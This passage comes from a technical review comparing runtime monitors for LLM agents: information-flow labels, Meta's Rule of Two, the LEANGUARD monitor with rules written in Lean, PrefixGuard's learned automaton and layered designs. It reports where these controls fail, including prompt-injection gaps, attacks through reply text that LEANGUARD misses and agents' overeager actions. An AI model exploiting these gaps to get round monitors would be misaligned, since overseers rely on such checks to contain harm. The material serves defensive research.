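Because labels combine but don't disappear, they tend to cover more and more of a session. This is called label creep. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, and one of them, at a random point, reads confidential data. If that call and every later one get the label, 10.5 calls are labelled on average. With four such reads, the average rises to 16.8 calls, or 84% of the session. Any rule that restricts labelled calls then applies to most of the session.

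Dividing the work among several agents can slow the spread of labels, because each agent has its own context. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this without running any language models. The simulated tasks had 20 tool calls, usually shared among five agents. When four of the calls were sensitive, routing messages through a central agent raised the share of labelled calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links between agents that needed to communicate. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents lowered the share, as did using more agents, although using more agents also created more connections to monitor.

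No layout stopped the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that operators also need a safe way to remove labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. *Sightline* (2026) tests a related idea by estimating which inputs influenced each tool call and dropping the labels of the others. It removed 50% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. An auditor could still replay the rule exactly, but the label would depend on a statistical estimate that might be wrong.

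*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES-style labels with its own tracker, NeuroTaint. On 140 cases in which the labelled data did not reach the action, the labels raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. NeuroTaint did worse on 14 harmless cases with several sources or overlapping topics, flagging all of them while the labels flagged nine.

Labels can also miss harm. In the same tests, they missed 23 of 40 cases in which data influenced the agent's choices without being copied into the action. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their guarantee covers data the agent passes along directly, but an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent uses.

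### Meta's Rule of Two

A much smaller state comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It names three properties that an agent can have in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent may have any two of these three properties without supervision. If it needs all three in one session, a person or another reliable check has to approve its work. A monitor can use three bits to record which properties a session has, and seven of the eight possible combinations are permitted without supervision.

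An operator can fix the properties before the session starts, for example by giving an agent private data and a way to send messages but only trusted inputs. The user then knows in advance whether approval will be needed, so the rule is simulatable in the sense described earlier. The monitor could instead set each bit when the agent first does what that bit records, such as reading private data. This would avoid some unnecessary approvals, but the verdict would again depend on steps the user might not see.

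The properties can also change within a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access and gives up external communication before it opens internal systems. This would work for the research comparison Kim and colleagues describe, because the agent could download the papers first and then open the design document offline. It would fail if the agent found halfway through that it needed another paper.

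The email example shows a gap in the rule. Suppose the question comes from an employee and the agent reads only trusted internal pages. The session has private data and outside email but no untrustworthy input, so the rule lets the agent send the confidential limit to a stranger. Meta says the rule is meant to reduce harm from prompt injection and does not cover an agent's own mistakes. The sample policies for FIDES and Flowsh have a similar gap, because they let an agent send data to people who aren't on the data's reader list if no untrusted data influenced the decision.

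If the question came in a customer's own message, the session would have all three properties. That is probably true of most customer-service sessions, so staff might have to approve a large share of the emails. Meta hasn't published how often its rule blocks harmless work or stops an attack.

### LEANGUARD and what its proof covers

A written rule can refer to many more events than three bits can record. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The monitor denies a call unless some rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds and nothing forbids it. It also denies the call if evidence is missing or unreadable.

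Like AWS's temporal policies, the rules can refer to earlier events. They can also be restricted to events that concern one customer, conversation or order, much as ACP keeps separate counts for each context. A shop could therefore require the customer to have confirmed this particular exchange, so that a confirmation for another order wouldn't count.

Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for the retail, airline and telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. They ran five Qwen models, with 278 conversations per model in each set-up:

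| | No monitor | LEANGUARD, bare denial | LEANGUARD, denial with reason and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Denied actions completed later, after the agent met the missing requirement | Not applicable | 5.5% | 9.1% |

With reasons and hints, the drop in completed tasks was small enough to be due to chance. Some denials were still wrong or too strict. Of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped, 164 broke no rules except two that were stricter than the benchmark's policy, and software faults stopped another 72.

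In a separate test on deliberate attacks, the agents had permission to read a customer's records but not to change anything. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time with LEANGUARD, compared with 57.9% without it. The share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many required changes that the agents had no permission to make. Telecom tasks rarely needed changes, so their completion rate stayed at about 75%.

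The proof covers the part of the monitor that makes decisions and shows that, for every possible history, the monitor allows a call only if the recorded evidence satisfies the formal rules. This rules out errors such as miscounting or treating a missing record as consent. The team also tested exact replay by rerunning the 7,720 recorded decisions from the τ²-bench conversations, and every decision came out the same.

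The proof doesn't show that people wrote the right rules or that the evidence is true. A wrong label like the one on C-77 would still cause a wrong denial. In the tests, a language model simulated the screen where customers confirmed changes, and it sometimes produced wrong confirmations.

The proof also does not cover harm done without tool calls. Attacks carried out through the text of the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel cases with LEANGUARD, compared with 41.0% without it.

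Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, suggests that an auditor should be able to find out, for each recorded action, which rules applied, where the software checked them, what the results were and what happened next. This could reveal that the software skipped a rule, but not that the rules miss a kind of harm. In that case, Besanson notes, the system is "auditable against the wrong specification".

### PrefixGuard's learned automaton

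When nobody can write the rule, a system can try to learn a small state from examples. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this. Its monitors predict whether an agent will fail at its task, not whether an action is harmful.

The software first sorts each step of a run into one of 16 or 32 event types that it learned from finished runs. The first monitor, a small neural network, updates a set of numbers after each event and estimates the risk that the run will soon fail. The second monitor is a finite automaton, like the table for the email rule but with a risk attached to each state. Huang and colleagues built it from the same events and outcomes as the neural network, not from the network's answers. They started with a tree of all the event sequences in the training runs, then merged branches with similar failure rates and continuations.

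The automata had between 5 and 32 states on average, depending on the benchmark. They kept about 91% of the neural monitor's score for ranking risky runs above safe ones. When set to target false alarms in 10% of successful runs, the neural monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs on the four benchmarks. When the researchers matched the automata's alarms to the neural monitor's, the automata repeated 71% to 98% of them. They also raised alarms that the neural monitor did not, and on one benchmark as few as 37% of their alarms matched the neural monitor's.

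A false alarm rate of one in ten successful runs is too high for a monitor that blocks actions, though it might be acceptable for choosing which runs a person should look at. Predicting failure is also a poor substitute for detecting harm, since the agent broke at least one of five rules about how to use its tools in 21 of 265 successful retail runs.

The automaton is easy to replay because each step depends only on the current state and the next event type. Its path is less useful as an explanation because the event types have no set meaning. An employee can't interpret "the run entered state 6" until somebody compares the path with the agent's actual steps.

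Huang and colleagues made the states more informative by adding a written rule that the agent must read something between any two changes. One state had an average failure risk of 13.8%. Within that state, the risk was 9.8% if the agent had followed the rule and was ready to make another change, 15.8% if it still had to read something first, and 30.8% if it had broken the rule.

### Fixed rules first, then a model

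An operator can use fixed rules for what people can specify and a language model for the rest. If the rules stop a share r of harmful actions and the model stops a share m of those that remain, then

coverage = r + (1 − r) × m

Suppose the rules stop 60 of 100 harmful actions and the model stops 70% of the other 40. Together they stop 60 + 28 = 88. Only the model's 28 denials then need statistical tests. But the model may catch a smaller share of those 40 than it usually would, because the rules have already removed the easy cases.

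False denials add up too. If the rules wrongly deny 0.2% of harmless actions and the model wrongly denies 0.4% of the rest, together they wrongly deny about 0.6% of harmless actions.

This design fails if an early rule allows too much. For example, a rule that allows every command in a folder may let a harmful one run before the model checks it. The operator can avoid this by using the first layer mostly to deny actions and keeping its permissions narrow.

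Flowsh, the design by Kim and colleagues, combines fixed rules with labels and human approval. It first blocks files and websites that are always forbidden, then uses labels to decide which other actions are safe. A person has to approve the rest. Flowsh holds back a command's changes to files until after this decision, so the person can judge what the command did instead of guessing from its text. It can't undo a web request, so it blocks unsafe ones and lets the agent ask to try again.

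Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a loose sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee an action was safe. On 17 office-style tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. These figures measure how much work Flowsh saves people but not how well those people decide on approval requests.

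### History that can only tighten a verdict

In another combination, the monitor first computes a verdict without history, and the history may only make it stricter:

v = the stricter of f(a) and g(a, h)

Here f is the history-blind check, g is the history-dependent one, and the order from least to most strict is allow, refer, deny. Anything f denies stays denied whatever happened earlier, so a misread approval or a hostile web page can't make the monitor allow a forbidden action. Users can also predict these denials without knowing the history.

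However, false denials can build up over a session. Suppose each step has a 0.2% chance of wrongly setting a label that never clears. After 200 steps, the chance that the session has the false label is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%, and the label then affects every later action it covers. If each error affected only one action, the chance of an error at step 200 would still be 0.2%.

Referring actions to a person instead of denying them makes such errors easier to correct, but too many referrals lead people to approve without reading. This design also can't use history to grant narrow permissions. For the task "refund the person who sent me money last week", f would have to allow refunds to anyone, so that g could deny refunds to everyone except that person.

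### State that expires or covers one task

False labels do less damage if the monitor discards its state after an hour or at the end of a task. Whether this is safe depends on what the state records. As with AWS's session resets, losing an approval makes the monitor stricter, but losing a warning about confidential data may allow a leak.

Approvals should therefore be short-lived and specific. In Flowsh, approval for a web request applies only to a stated destination and a single command. LEANGUARD accepts a customer's confirmation only once, for exactly the action the customer saw. This single-use rule can still cause a false denial. If a refund times out and the software can't tell whether it went through, LEANGUARD treats the approval as used, so the customer may have to wait even though no money has moved.

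A confidentiality label should last as long as the agent can use the data. Meta's fresh session works as a reset because the agent starts with an empty context. But if the old session saved the confidential figure in a file of notes, the new one could read it there. Flowsh, like Tether, keeps labels on files, so any later session that reads the notes gets the label too.

### The designs compared

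The table compares these designs with a language model that reads the transcript. M marks an entry based on a measurement, and R marks one based on reasoning alone. The measurements come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the designs.

| Design | Coverage | Predictability | Reproducibility | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions, no history | Direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9% with read-only access, but harmless tasks completed fell to 12.5% (M) | High if users know the permissions (R) | Exact (R) | Good: only the request and the rule to check (R) |
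| Rule of Two | Limits harm from prompt injection, not agent mistakes (R) | High if the operator fixes the properties in advance (R) | Exact from three bits (R) | Good: three facts to check (R) |
| Data labels | No attack that broke the policy succeeded in AgentDojo (M) | Low if users can't see what the agent reads (R) | Exact if the operator stores the labels (R) | Fair: a reviewer can trace a wrong label, but it may have spread (R) |
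| LEANGUARD | No forbidden call ran, but harm through replies remained (M) | Fair: users can learn the rules but may not see the evidence (R) | All 7,720 replayed verdicts matched (M) | Good: names the failed rule, though the evidence may be wrong (R) |
| PrefixGuard's automaton | Kept 91% of the neural monitor's score for predicting task failure (M); harm untested | Low: event types have no set meaning (R) | Exact for a fixed version (R) | Weak without the original steps (R) |
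| Language model reading the transcript | Auto mode stopped 83% of 52 overeager actions (M) | Low: irrelevant text changed 11% of guard models' verdicts on harmful requests (M) | Imperfect: model judges in other tasks changed some verdicts (M) | Weak: the stated reason may be incomplete (M, in other tasks) |
| Fixed rules, then a model | Higher than the rules alone (R) | High for the rules, low for the model (R) | Exact for the rules only (R) | Good if the record names the layer that decided (R) |
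| History only tightens | At least that of the history-blind check (R) | High for actions that the first check denies (R) | Depends on the history-dependent check (R) | Weak unless a person can clear a false label (R) |
| Expiring or one-task state | Falls if a warning expires before the danger does (R) | Fair if users can see when it expires (R) | Exact if the operator stores the times (R) | Good: less old state to correct (R) |
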